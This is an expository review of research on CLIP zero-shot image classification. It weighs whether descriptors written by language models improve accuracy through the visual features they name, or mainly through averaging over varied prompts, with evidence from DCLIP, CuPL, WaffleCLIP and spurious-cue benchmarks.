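# Whether class descriptors written by language models make CLIP classify images by the intended features

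## How CLIP classifies with text, and what it would mean to use the intended features

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a text fits an image. Because the text can be anything, CLIP can sort images into classes that nobody trained it to recognize. The user writes a sentence for each class, and the classifier picks the class whose sentence scores highest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification. Since 2022, several groups have had language models write the sentences. The hen class, for example, gets phrases such as "a hen, which has two legs" in addition to "a photo of a hen", and the classifier averages their scores. This usually raises accuracy a little, but researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the phrases make CLIP use the features they describe, such as the legs and the beak. Another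 is that averaging over almost any set of prompts would have the same effect. The answer matters to anyone who hopes such phrases will make CLIP rely less on misleading cues, such as the scenery behind the bird.

### The zero-shot rule

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of two networks. The image encoder, a ResNet or a Vision Transformer (ViT), turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder does the same for a sentence. A linear map then takes each list into a shared space, and the resulting lists are called embeddings. When two embeddings are scaled to length one, their inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is highest when they point the same way.

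CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step, it computed the cosine similarity between every image and every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, and training adjusted both encoders to raise the scores of the true pairs and lower those of the mismatched ones. This objective doesn't single out the object in the picture. Any feature that helps match a photograph with its caption is useful, so the lake behind a duck may help as much as the duck.

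Write $f(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $g(t)$ for the embedding of text $t$, both of length one. The zero-shot prediction is

$$\hat{c}(x)=\arg\max_{c}\; f(x)\cdot g(\text{“a photo of a } c\text{”}).$$

CLIP also divides the cosines by a temperature and turns them into probabilities, which doesn't change their ranking. The text encoder in effect produces the weights of a linear classifier, one vector per class. Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1,000 object classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images.

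### From hand-written templates to descriptors

A class name alone makes a poor prompt because it can be ambiguous and because captions on the web are seldom a single word. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and "boxer" could be a dog or an athlete. Radford and colleagues found that the template "A photo of a {label}." improved accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and that hints about the domain ("a type of pet", "a satellite photo of") helped on specialised datasets.

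They then wrote 80 templates for ImageNet, including "a photo of a big {label}" and "a photo of a small {label}", filled in the class name, and averaged the 80 text embeddings into a single class vector. This raised accuracy by another 3.5 points. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) still builds its zero-shot classifiers by averaging over 40 templates. The 3.5 points do not come from describing the class, because the templates add nothing specific to it. The words around "hen" in "a bad photo of a hen" apply equally well to ducks.

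Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, kept the averaging and changed the text. They asked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, "What are useful features for distinguishing a {category name} in a photo?" and took each item of the answer as a descriptor. For a lemur the list runs to a long tail, large eyes, clawed hands and feet, and so on. The class name stays in every prompt, because descriptors are relative: a mouse's "long tail" is shorter than an elephant's "short tail". If $D(c)$ is the set of descriptors for class $c$, the score is

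$$s(c,x)=\frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d\in D(c)} f(x)\cdot g(\text{“}c\text{, which has } d\text{”}),$$

and the prediction is again the class with the highest score. Later papers call the method DCLIP.

In an example with invented scores, CLIP must classify a photograph of a hen as either hen or duck. Under the plain rule, "a photo of a hen" scores 0.25 and "a photo of a duck" scores 0.26, so CLIP wrongly predicts duck. Under the descriptor rule, "hen, which has two legs" scores 0.27, "hen, which has a red comb" 0.30 and "hen, which has a small beak" 0.27, an average of 0.28. The duck prompts, with webbed feet, a flat bill and a broad body, score 0.25, 0.26 and 0.27, an average of 0.26, so CLIP now predicts hen. Menon and Vondrick treat the separate scores as an explanation, which here would be that the comb counted most. But all three hen prompts also contain the word "hen", and 0.30 is the score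 of the whole phrase. To learn whether the comb contributed anything, one would have to replace "a red comb" with other words and see whether the score fell.

Averaging similarities over descriptors is nearly the same as averaging text embeddings over templates. The mean of several inner products with $f(x)$ equals the inner product of $f(x)$ with the mean of the text embeddings, so the descriptor rule also compares the image with a class vector. The one difference is that the usual template ensemble, as given in *PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), rescales the class vector to length one, whereas Menon and Vondrick's mean of similarities does not. A mean of unit vectors gets shorter the more they point apart, so their rule slightly lowers the score of a class with scattered descriptors. They chose it because it shows how much each descriptor contributes to the score.

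### Intended features and spurious cues

Menon and Vondrick hoped that descriptors would encourage CLIP to use "the features we want to be used". In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) distinguish such intended features from shortcuts. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on test images from the same distribution as the training images but fails on images from a different distribution, whereas a rule that uses the intended features does well on both. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the picture. The network learned the positions, so its accuracy was high on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to chance when the shapes moved.

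For birds, the intended features are properties of the animal that define its class, such as the beak or the feet. A spurious cue is a property that is correlated with the class in the data but doesn't define it. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes such cues as correlated with the label but not causally related to it. In a photo of a sparrow over a lake, for example, the bird's beak and unwebbed feet are evidence for "landbird". The water is evidence for "waterbird" only because waterbirds are often near water, so a classifier that answers "waterbird" has used the spurious cue.

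Which features count as intended is a choice, or as Geirhos and colleagues put it, "in the eye of the beholder". A birdwatcher who has to name one of several hundred species can reasonably use the habitat, such as water, but the same water is a spurious cue if the task is to classify the animal in any setting.

The zero-shot rule allows a sharper statement. Let $w_W$ and $w_L$ be the class vectors for waterbird and landbird. The prediction is "waterbird" when $f(x)\cdot(w_W-w_L)$ is positive. Paste the same sparrow once onto a lake and once onto a forest, and this margin moves by

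$$\big(f(x_{\text{lake}})-f(x_{\text{forest}})\big)\cdot(w_W-w_L).$$

For a classifier that ignored the background the quantity would be zero. Descriptors never touch $f(x)$; they enter on the text side only. What they can do is turn $w_W-w_L$ so that a change of scenery moves the margin less, relative to the move that swapping the sparrow for a gull would cause. There is a good deal to turn away from. When You and colleagues plotted CLIP's embeddings of such bird pictures in two dimensions, the points separated by background and hardly at all by type of bird. (Plots of this kind distort distances, so they are a hint and no more.)

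### Waterbirds, CelebA and worst-group accuracy

Waterbirds is the standard test for reliance on the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of a collection of photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training images, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background. In the test images, half of each class is on land and half is on water.

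Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in each group taken separately, and then the lowest of the four. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) gives these zero-shot figures for a CLIP model:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 94.8% | 53.4% |
| Waterbird | 50.7% | 92.0% |

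The worst-group accuracy is 50.7%, for waterbirds on land, while random guessing between the two classes would get 50%. The wrong background lowers accuracy by about 41 points for both kinds of bird.

An average can hide this. The plain mean of the four cells is 72.7%, but it rises to about 92% if the groups are weighted by their share of the skewed training set, as Sagawa and colleagues do. Waterbirds on land make up only 56 of that set's 4,795 images, so a classifier could get every waterbird on land wrong and lose only about one point of the weighted average. One network that Sagawa and colleagues trained only briefly scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% in its worst group.

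A classifier can have low worst-group accuracy without using the background. One that always answered "landbird", for example, would score zero in its worst group. So it helps to also compare accuracy on the same type of bird across backgrounds. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) includes one backbone (the image network inside CLIP) whose weakest group is landbirds on water, at 34.6%, and another whose weakest group is waterbirds on land, at 50.9%. The two lean towards different classes, but both lose more than 30 points on each type of bird when the background changes.

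The other common test uses CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The model must tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious cue is gender, because few of the blond people are men. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. These are real photographs, so researchers can't make more images of blond men by pasting pictures together.

Zero-shot CLIP never trains on either dataset, so any dependence on the cue has to come from its original web data. This changes which dataset is harder. A ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. In *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, Zhang and Ré (2022) measured worst-group accuracies of 36.6% on Waterbirds (92.2% on average) and 74.0% on CelebA (81.9% on average) for zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50 backbone.

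Comparisons are safest within one paper, because different papers may score different images. For the same backbone on Waterbirds, An and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 16.07%. That is 9 out of 56, and the smallest training group has 56 images, so they probably scored the training images. In a group that small, one image changes the accuracy by 1.8 points.

### Three claims

Discussions of descriptors tend not to separate three claims, which need different experiments. The first is that descriptors raise accuracy, and a comparison with a plain prompt tests this. The second is that CLIP responds to the descriptors' meaning, so that a true description works better than a false or empty one. Testing this requires swapping the descriptors' wording. The third is that CLIP relies less on spurious cues when it uses descriptors, and testing this requires a table like the one above. Menon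 and Vondrick's phrase about the features we want suggests all three claims.

Accuracy can rise even if CLIP doesn't respond to the content of the added text. The 80 hand-written templates don't describe any class, yet they add 3.5 points. More directly, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023, *Waffling around for Performance*) replaced the descriptors with random words and character strings and got about the same average gain.

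A rise in accuracy also doesn't show that the background matters less. Most benchmarks use test images with their usual backgrounds, so a classifier that relied on the background a little more might well score higher. Even on Waterbirds, landbirds on land make up about 73% of the average under the skewed weights, so two more points on that group would raise the average by about 1.5 points without changing worst-group accuracy. The average can also fall while worst-group accuracy rises. In the study that the table comes from, switching off some internal components of CLIP's image network raised accuracy on the mismatched groups to 74.6% (waterbirds on land) and 74.4% (landbirds on water), but lowered it on the matched groups to 81.4% and 85.7%. Worst-group accuracy rose by nearly 24 points, while the weighted average fell from about 92% to about 84%.

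CLIP can respond to the content of a prompt and still rely on a spurious cue, because the prompt may describe that cue. *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification* (2023) adds each bird's habitat to its descriptors, including Menon and Vondrick's, and CLIP's zero-shot accuracy improves on two large sets of bird photographs. Longer prompts might account for some of that gain. If the habitat words themselves improve accuracy, CLIP is responding to the content of the prompt by using the background.

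Naming the background in the prompt to neutralise it does not reliably help either. An and colleagues had CLIP estimate the background and added "on land" or "on water" to the class prompts. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 47.28% to 66.07% with the ViT-B/32 backbone but fell from 26.79% to 16.07% with ViT-B/16. The fall amounts to six birds if the group is the 56 training images. CLIP does respond to such words, since in a separate test on ImageNet pictures, half of them altered (upside down, blurred, covered in snow), it picked the phrase that fitted the picture's condition about 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

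## The case that descriptors give CLIP visual evidence

People tell a hen from a duck by its comb, beak and feet, and can name those features when asked. Menon and Vondrick want CLIP to work the same way: "To find a hen, look for its beak; its feathers; and more." On this view, descriptors raise accuracy because CLIP uses each one to check the image for another trait. For this to work, the language model must list traits that are visible in photographs, and CLIP must score a phrase higher when the image shows the trait. The differences in score must also be large enough to change the predicted class.

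### What GPT-3 supplies

Menon and Vondrick generated the descriptors with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. They followed their question with the first words of an answer and a hyphen, which was usually enough to produce a bulleted list. Sometimes they also put a sample list, such as the lemur's, before the question. They did not tune the wording after their first run over the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The descriptors cover colours, shapes, parts, counts and relationships. The list for a school bus includes a stop sign, and the lists for a shoe store and a barber shop both include a cash register.

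GPT-3 learned from text alone, but Menon and Vondrick argue that this text includes many descriptions by people who had seen what they described. They support this with two comparisons. First, they took descriptors from OPT, a family of language models in several sizes. The small models' descriptors could lower accuracy, and gains appeared only above a certain size. If any extra text would do, the size of the model that wrote it should matter less, though small models may also write more garbled or repetitive lists, which could hurt for reasons unrelated to visual knowledge. Second, they tried dictionary definitions from Wiktionary. With the ViT-B/32 backbone, these gave 57.91% on ImageNet, against 58.99% for the class name alone and 62.97% for GPT-3's descriptors. They attribute this to definitions seldom describing what a thing looks like. Their four figures for definitions from WordNet,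 a lexical database, are identical to the second decimal to those for a different experiment, in which they scored each class by its best descriptor instead of the mean, so one of the two columns is probably a copying mistake.

### Descriptor scores as explanations

Across four backbones, Menon and Vondrick report accuracy gains of 3.2 to 4.5 percentage points on ImageNet and up to 7.2 points on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. They emphasize explaining decisions through the separate descriptor scores as much as they emphasize accuracy. In one example, plain CLIP misclassifies an airliner as an albatross, while the descriptor classifier gives low scores to the bird traits and high scores to the aircraft traits. They write that a user can know CLIP predicted "tiger" "because the model saw its stripes rather than its tail".

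The scores don't justify the word "saw". As with the hen and its comb, every phrase contains the class name, and CLIP also compares each phrase with the whole picture. Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, object that such explanations are only text, with no link to a part of the image. Their method clusters the image into object parts, marks each part (with a red circle, for example) and finds the descriptors that fit it best. Adding these descriptors to the classifier raises ImageNet accuracy by about 2 to 3.75 points over baselines built on earlier descriptor methods. The gain shows that phrases tied to object parts can help, but it isn't a zero-shot result, because they took the descriptors from ImageNet's validation images, sorted by class, and measured accuracy on the same images.

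Better evidence that CLIP responds to the described traits comes from classes that became widely known only after OpenAI had trained it. Menon and Vondrick added pictures of two such classes to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images: the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, and the word game Wordle. For each class they ranked all the images by score and looked at the top ten. With descriptors, the top ten included every new picture of the class. With the class name alone, it included no Wordle pictures (keyboards ranked higher) and one picture of the ship, in which CLIP could read the name painted on the hull. The names meant little to CLIP, and Menon and Vondrick present these descriptors as working without reference to the class name, so the described traits are the natural explanation. The test is tiny, though, with only two classes, and the paper is inconsistent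 about the number of images, giving five for each class in one place and implying ten of the ship in another.

Menon and Vondrick also edited descriptors by hand to correct a bias. Both plain CLIP and the descriptor classifier recognised Western weddings best, and GPT-3 mostly described the groom as wearing a tuxedo. The researchers collected ten wedding photographs from each of four traditions (Western African, Chinese, Japanese and Northern Indian) and wrote a version of the descriptors for each, replacing "tuxedo" with "dashiki", for example. The classifier answered "wedding" if any of the five versions, including the original, scored higher than every other class. Accuracy on the non-Western weddings rose markedly, but some of the rise may have come from giving the class five chances to win instead of one, rather than from the new descriptors. Separating the two effects would require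 counting the pictures of other things that the five versions wrongly classify as weddings, or testing five versions that all mention tuxedos.

### Whole sentences for each class

Pratt, Covert and colleagues (2022) developed a similar method, CuPL (Customized Prompts via Language models), at about the same time in *What does a platypus look like?*. They asked GPT-3 for full sentences instead of a list. For ImageNet they wrote five questions, such as "How can you identify a(n) {}?", and drew ten answers to each at a high temperature to make the answers more varied. The resulting 50 sentences per class replace the hand-written templates used to build the class vector. One sentence for the tree frog mentions its large eyes, which help to distinguish it from other frogs. A general template could not include that detail because it would be false of most classes.

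CuPL was compared with a strong baseline, the full set of templates that Radford and colleagues wrote for each dataset (80 for ImageNet). With the ViT-L/14 backbone, CuPL improved accuracy on all 15 datasets, including from 75.54% to 76.69% on ImageNet. The average gain was 1.4 points, but textures (+6.5), scenes (+4.0) and aircraft types (+3.2) account for two thirds of the total, and the gain was less than a point on ten datasets. A simpler version that used the same three questions for every dataset improved accuracy on 13 datasets but reduced it by 1.0 point on car models and 2.1 on satellite images.

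The three large gains came on datasets for which Radford and colleagues had written only two to eight templates, while CuPL used 20 to 60 sentences, so some of the improvement could come from averaging over more prompts. That can't fully explain the gain on ImageNet, where CuPL uses fewer prompts than the baseline and even 25 sentences per class beat the 80 templates. CuPL's sentences also gave higher accuracy than Wikipedia descriptions and the definitions of the ImageNet classes, and larger versions of GPT-3 gave higher accuracy than smaller ones.

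Pratt and colleagues also tested whether the described parts affect the decision. They used Shapley values, which give each region of an image a share of the credit for a prediction, based on how the class's probability changes as regions are added in many different orders. In one example, CLIP has to tell a Schipperke from a Groenendael, two black Belgian dogs with pointed ears but different tails. GPT-3's sentences mention the Schipperke's tail ten times, and the tail counts heavily towards "Schipperke" when CLIP uses those sentences but not when it uses the templates. The same is true of the frog's eyes.

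They then repeated this on a larger scale with PartImageNet, a dataset that outlines the head, body, legs and tail of the animals in some ImageNet pictures. For each class and each part they computed

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\big(\mathrm{SV}_{\text{CuPL}}(x,\text{part})-\mathrm{SV}_{\text{templates}}(x,\text{part})\big),$$

where $\mathrm{SV}$ is the part's Shapley value for the correct class and the sum runs over the $N$ images of the class. They compared the result with how often the sentences mention the part, and the two were strongly correlated. They conclude that "the descriptive prompts cause the model to weigh semantically important regions more heavily".

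This is the most direct evidence for the view in its early literature, because it concerns the link between the words, the image and the decision. A control with false descriptions would make it stronger. GPT-3 tends to mention the parts that distinguish an animal, and a classifier that improved for some other reason might also rely more on those parts. If descriptions emphasizing the Schipperke's ears shifted the attribution from the tail to the ears, the words would clearly be responsible.

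### Do description scores survive a change of data?

Feng, Bair and Kolter (2023), in *Text Descriptions are Compressive and Invariant Representations for Visual Learning*, make the more ambitious claim that scores on descriptions hold up better than the image embedding when the data change. They ask GPT-3 for "a long list of descriptions" of each class and join each item to the class name, as DCLIP does. If $z$ is the image embedding and the rows of a matrix $U$ are the text embeddings of all the prompts, then $h=Uz$ lists the image's score on each prompt. ImageNet has 6,804 prompts, including an averaged template prompt for each class. A classifier then learns weights for these scores from a few labelled images, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero.

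Feng and colleagues base their argument on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. A robust representation should contain a lot of information about an image's class and little about which dataset the image comes from, since a classifier can't depend on dataset quirks that its inputs don't contain. They estimated both amounts on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, and on two later test sets that other researchers built to resemble it. The description scores had nearly as much information about the class as the image embedding did, and much less about the dataset.

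There are reasons to doubt that this shows descriptors are robust. Because $h$ is computed from $z$, it can't contain more information than $z$ about anything, so only the size of the drop is informative. If there are more prompts than the embedding has dimensions (512 for ViT-B/16, the paper's default backbone) and the prompts are varied enough, one can recover $z$ exactly from $h$. The two would then contain the same information, and any measured gap would come from the estimation method. Most importantly, the scores on the averaged templates alone had even less information about the dataset than the scores that included descriptors. By this measure, adding descriptors gave the scores more information about the class but made them less invariant to the dataset.

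Feng and colleagues' zero-shot accuracies support the same conclusion. "Both" is a weighted average in which the templates count five times as much as the descriptors.

| Test set | Seven templates | Descriptors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.78% | 65.89% | 69.52% |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 62.23% | 59.19% | 62.97% |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and other renditions) | 77.72% | 72.75% | 77.85% |
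| ImageNet-A (photographs that defeat other classifiers) | 50.64% | 46.11% | 50.87% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.38% | 44.84% | 48.91% |
| ObjectNet (objects at odd angles and in odd places) | 54.31% | 49.60% | 54.58% |

Descriptors alone score lower than templates on every dataset, and the gap is larger on each changed dataset (3.0 to 5.0 points) than on ImageNet (2.9). Adding descriptors to the templates raises the score by 0.1 to 0.7 points. Roth and colleagues found a similar pattern for DCLIP, which scored slightly below a plain prompt on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A and slightly above it on sketches.

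The few-shot results support the view better. With 32 labelled images per class, the classifier built on prompt scores beat one trained directly on image embeddings by 2.5 points on ImageNet and by a larger margin, 3.5 to 10.2 points, on the changed datasets. But the prompts include class names and templates as well as descriptors, and the zero-shot templates in the table, which use no labelled images, beat this 32-shot classifier on four of the five changed datasets. The advantage on changed data seems to come from the link to text, and descriptors add little to that link beyond what the class name gives.

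### How large is the gain?

Menon and Vondrick's main comparison uses the bare class name as its baseline and omits the words "a photo of a" from both the baseline and the descriptor prompts. This favours the descriptors, because a bare name is a poor prompt and a descriptor prompt at least reads like part of a sentence. Any gain the comparison shows therefore includes whatever benefit any surrounding words would bring.

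Roth and colleagues noticed the problem and started both kinds of prompt with "A photo of a". The table shows DCLIP's gain in points in each comparison, using the ViT-B/32 backbone.

| Dataset | Against the bare class name | With "A photo of a" on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| ImageNetV2 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| CUB (bird species) | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 5.1 | 2.5 |
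| Places365 (scenes) | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Food101 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| Oxford Pets | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Describable Textures | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 3.4 | 1.2 |

On ImageNet, the template raises the baseline from 58.46% to 62.01%, but DCLIP only from 62.97% to 63.12%. So the template alone, which describes no visual features, provides about three quarters of the original gain. Radford and colleagues measured a gain of only 1.3 points from this template on ImageNet, so the two baselines may also differ in other ways, such as the list of class names. The bird dataset is the exception, since DCLIP's gain there is slightly larger in the second comparison.

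DCLIP's gain nearly disappears when the baseline is the 80 templates. Menon and Vondrick report in an appendix that descriptors combined with all 80 templates beat the templates alone by 0.28 to 0.47 points, depending on the backbone. For ViT-B/32 the gain is 0.39 points, or 195 of the 50,000 validation images. Without the templates, DCLIP scores lower than they do, at 75.00% against 75.54% with ViT-L/14, according to Pratt and colleagues, who suggest that the rigid list format reduces accuracy. CuPL's gain of 1.15 points over the 80 templates is therefore better accuracy evidence for descriptors. DCLIP's gain of about a point over a single template is no larger than the gain Roth and colleagues got from random words.

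Some recent papers still compare descriptors with a weak baseline. *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (Kim, Bae and Kim, 2025) reports 38.5% for plain zero-shot CLIP on CUB and 53.0% for DCLIP's descriptors, an apparent gain of more than 14 points. But Roth and colleagues measured 51.3% for the plain prompt on the same dataset with a backbone of the same type.

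### Faults in the descriptors

GPT-3's lists contain many descriptors that a photo can't show. Menon and Vondrick found descriptions of taste and smell for "jackfruit", and the same descriptor repeated several times for "hair spray". GPT-3 described a wasp for "Vespa", a make of scooter in ImageNet, because the word means "wasp" in Italian. Roth and colleagues also report "a sour and spicy smell", a class described as both "steamed" and "fried", and "webbed feet" for Peking duck, which is a dish in that dataset.

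Some of these problems are easy to fix. If the prompt says "Vespa scooter", the language model won't describe a wasp. Pratt and colleagues include the type of thing in the question, so GPT-3 describes "a pet boxer" and not an athlete. Menon and Vondrick expect larger language models to produce less repetition. Contradictory descriptors do less damage than they seem to, because the scores are averaged and a steamed dumpling can score well on one phrase and poorly on another. Averaging doesn't justify including smells, which a photo can't show. If accuracy rises even though the lists include them, either the visible traits outweigh the useless ones or the content of the phrases matters less than this view assumes.

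True descriptors can also be too general to help. On a dataset of car models, DCLIP scored 1.5 points below the plain prompt. Roth and colleagues suspect that different BMW models received nearly the same generic descriptors, which pulled their class vectors together.

Kim and colleagues try to improve descriptor quality by generating better descriptions and filtering them. They ask GPT-3.5 for the visible components of a class and then for a one-line summary of each, with the class's Wikipedia page as a source. In one example, GPT-3.5 described the black-footed albatross's beak as short without the Wikipedia page and correctly as long with it. The researchers then keep the ten descriptions that rank highest on a combination of CLIP's similarity score and an estimate of which training images help the classifier. Their descriptions beat DCLIP's on eight of nine datasets in a zero-shot test,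 by 0.15 to more than 11 points. But the filter needs labelled images, so a classifier that uses it is not strictly zero-shot.

An example in the same study casts some doubt on the premise that CLIP can detect what a phrase describes. When Kim and colleagues filtered descriptions of a bus by CLIP's similarity score alone, the selected descriptions included "The information could not be found", an error message from GPT-3.5. Menon and Vondrick had found milder cases. Two of the top ten images for "lion, which has tawny or golden fur" were of Chow Chows, and stock photos of jaguars ranked highly for "jaguar, which is a large, stocky cat".

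Feng and colleagues present their selected descriptors as a sign that the method finds sensible features. Many of the CIFAR-10 descriptors are sensible, such as floppy ears for dogs and bulging eyes for frogs. The three with the largest weights for horses were hooves, temperament and intelligence. Intelligence isn't visible in a photograph, but the prompt was "horses which has intelligence", so the class name alone could explain the descriptor's large weight.

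## The case that the gain comes from averaging prompts

Every descriptor prompt includes the class name, which might be enough on its own to produce a correct answer. Roth and colleagues tested this by keeping the name and replacing the descriptors, first with ones written for other classes and then with gibberish. If CLIP gained accuracy by checking images for the described features, these replacements should have removed the gain. On average they removed little of it, so Roth and colleagues concluded that the gain comes mainly from averaging over varied prompts.

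### One random set of descriptors for every class

They began with DCLIP's own phrases. For each dataset, they pooled the descriptors of all classes, randomly drew as many as a class has on average, and attached the same set to every class name. On ImageNet, hens and lemurs might both get "a stop sign", a phrase from the school bus's list. Because every class had the same descriptors, the descriptors couldn't be used to distinguish one class from another.

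With the ViT-B/32 backbone, the plain prompt "A photo of a {class}." averaged 57.34% over eight datasets, DCLIP 58.56% and the shared set 58.16%. The shared set thus achieved two thirds of DCLIP's gain, and doubling its number of phrases raised its average to 58.29%. The remaining gap comes from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, where the shared set scored 39.74%, a point below the plain prompt. Over the other seven datasets, the shared set averaged 60.79% and DCLIP 60.74%. EuroSAT's ten classes have only 25 phrases between them in the descriptor files that Roth (2023) published with the code, so a shared set of average size holds only two or three.

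The shared set still carries some information, because its phrases come from the dataset. On Food101 they are about food, and on Oxford Pets they are about cats and dogs. Such phrases can't separate a boxer from a beagle, but they may help CLIP interpret "boxer" as an animal. The shared set beat DCLIP on both datasets, with 83.82% against 82.79% on food and 87.04% against 86.54% on pets. Testing whether averaging alone is enough requires text without any topic.

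### Random words and characters

WaffleCLIP uses two types of string, random words such as "foot loud" and random characters such as "jmhj, !J#m". The strings match the average length of the dataset's class names, so names that average two words of four letters give strings like "aks@, pg2f". Each string replaces a descriptor, as in "A photo of a hen, which has jmhj, !J#m." Every class gets the same strings. By default, Roth and colleagues use 15 of each type, or 30 prompts per class, and average the accuracy over seven random draws. Halving or doubling the number of strings changes accuracy little. Four pairs of strings come close to DCLIP, and a single pair beats the plain prompt.

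WaffleCLIP averaged 58.57% accuracy with ViT-B/32, and DCLIP averaged 58.56%. The table shows how much each method changed accuracy relative to the plain prompt, in percentage points.

| Dataset | DCLIP | One shared random set of descriptors | WaffleCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | +1.1 | +0.9 | +1.3 |
| ImageNetV2 | +1.1 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| CUB (bird species) | +1.2 | +1.4 | +1.1 |
| EuroSAT | +2.5 | −1.0 | +3.5 |
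| Places365 | +1.4 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| Food101 | +0.2 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Oxford Pets | +1.5 | +2.0 | +0.6 |
| Describable Textures | +0.8 | +0.2 | 0.0 |
| Mean | +1.2 | +0.8 | +1.2 |

The exact tie is partly luck. More than a third of WaffleCLIP's total gain comes from EuroSAT, where its accuracy varied by about a point from one draw of random strings to the next. On ImageNet, where accuracy varied by only about a tenth of a point between draws, random strings beat DCLIP by 0.2 points.

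DCLIP keeps a small lead over WaffleCLIP on the other two backbones, averaging 69.14% against 68.95% with ViT-L/14 and 54.77% against 54.20% with ResNet-50. Random strings gave about 90% of DCLIP's gain over the plain prompt with ViT-L/14 and 75% with ResNet-50. Random words alone reached 55.24% on ResNet-50, which is better than DCLIP, but did slightly worse than WaffleCLIP's mixture of random words and random characters on the other two backbones. The mixture is the fairer comparison because nobody could have known in advance which type of string would suit which backbone.

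DCLIP beat random strings on all three backbones on only two datasets, pets (by 0.8 to 1.9 points) and textures (by 0.8 to 2.7). On pets, the gain probably comes from mentioning animals, because the shared random set, which mentions animals but can't distinguish breeds, did about as well as DCLIP. Random strings with ViT-L/14 scored 1.3 points below the plain prompt on that dataset. On textures, DCLIP also beat the shared set on all three backbones, so the phrases specific to each class may be helping. Most of the class names are adjectives, such as "striped" or "pitted", and GPT-3's lists effectively define them, describing "striped", for example, as "alternating light and dark bands".

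### Giving classes the wrong descriptors

The random strings show that CLIP can gain accuracy without a true description, but not whether a false description would lower accuracy. Roth and colleagues tested this by reassigning and scrambling GPT-3's phrases, and their supplement repeats the tests on the other two backbones. The figures are again averages over the eight datasets.

| What follows the class name | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ResNet-50 |
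|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain prompt) | 57.34% | 67.34% | 52.51% |
| The class's own descriptors (DCLIP) | 58.56% | 69.14% | 54.77% |
| Another class's whole list | 55.03% | 65.69% | 51.72% |
| A separate random set for each class | 56.82% | 67.57% | 53.32% |
| A separate random set, five times as large | 58.02% | 68.93% | 54.90% |
| The class's own descriptors with the words scrambled | 57.55% | 67.91% | 54.31% |

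Swapping whole lists between classes lowered accuracy the most. For example, the hen's prompts might mention the lemur's long tail and clawed hands. Accuracy fell below that of the plain prompt on every backbone, so CLIP does respond to the phrases. But the class name still has more influence. With swapped lists, CLIP classified 59.62% of ImageNet images correctly among 1,000 classes, compared with 62.01% for the plain prompt and 63.12% for the correct lists.

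The loss of accuracy varied greatly between datasets. On EuroSAT, accuracy fell from 43.29% to 33.63%. GPT-3 describes a river as "a long, thin line of water" and a forest as "a large area of trees", and a classifier that attaches the river's phrases to the word "forest" will mistake some rivers for forests. The effect of a swap depends on which classes exchange lists. In the result files from Roth, seven random swaps on EuroSAT with ResNet-50 gave accuracies from 21.8% to 35.9%, and the best swap beat the correct lists, which scored 34.3%.

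Swapping the descriptor lists barely changed accuracy on the bird species in CUB, which was 52.47% with the correct lists and 52.52% with swapped ones. The difference was also within a tenth of a point on the other two backbones. On the breeds in Oxford Pets, swapping made little difference with the two ViT backbones but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with ResNet-50. Correct and swapped lists both beat the plain prompt by 1.2 points on birds, so DCLIP seems to keep its whole gain on CUB even when each species is given another bird's descriptors.

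The lists for different birds may be so alike that swapping them changes little, or CLIP may be unable to use the details in which they differ. The swapping test can't show which explanation is right. In either case, CLIP uses the descriptors only at a coarse level, such as that a forest shouldn't have a line of water. The marks a birdwatcher would use to tell species apart make no measurable difference, though descriptors ought to help most on these datasets, since the classes look alike and differ in small parts of the body.

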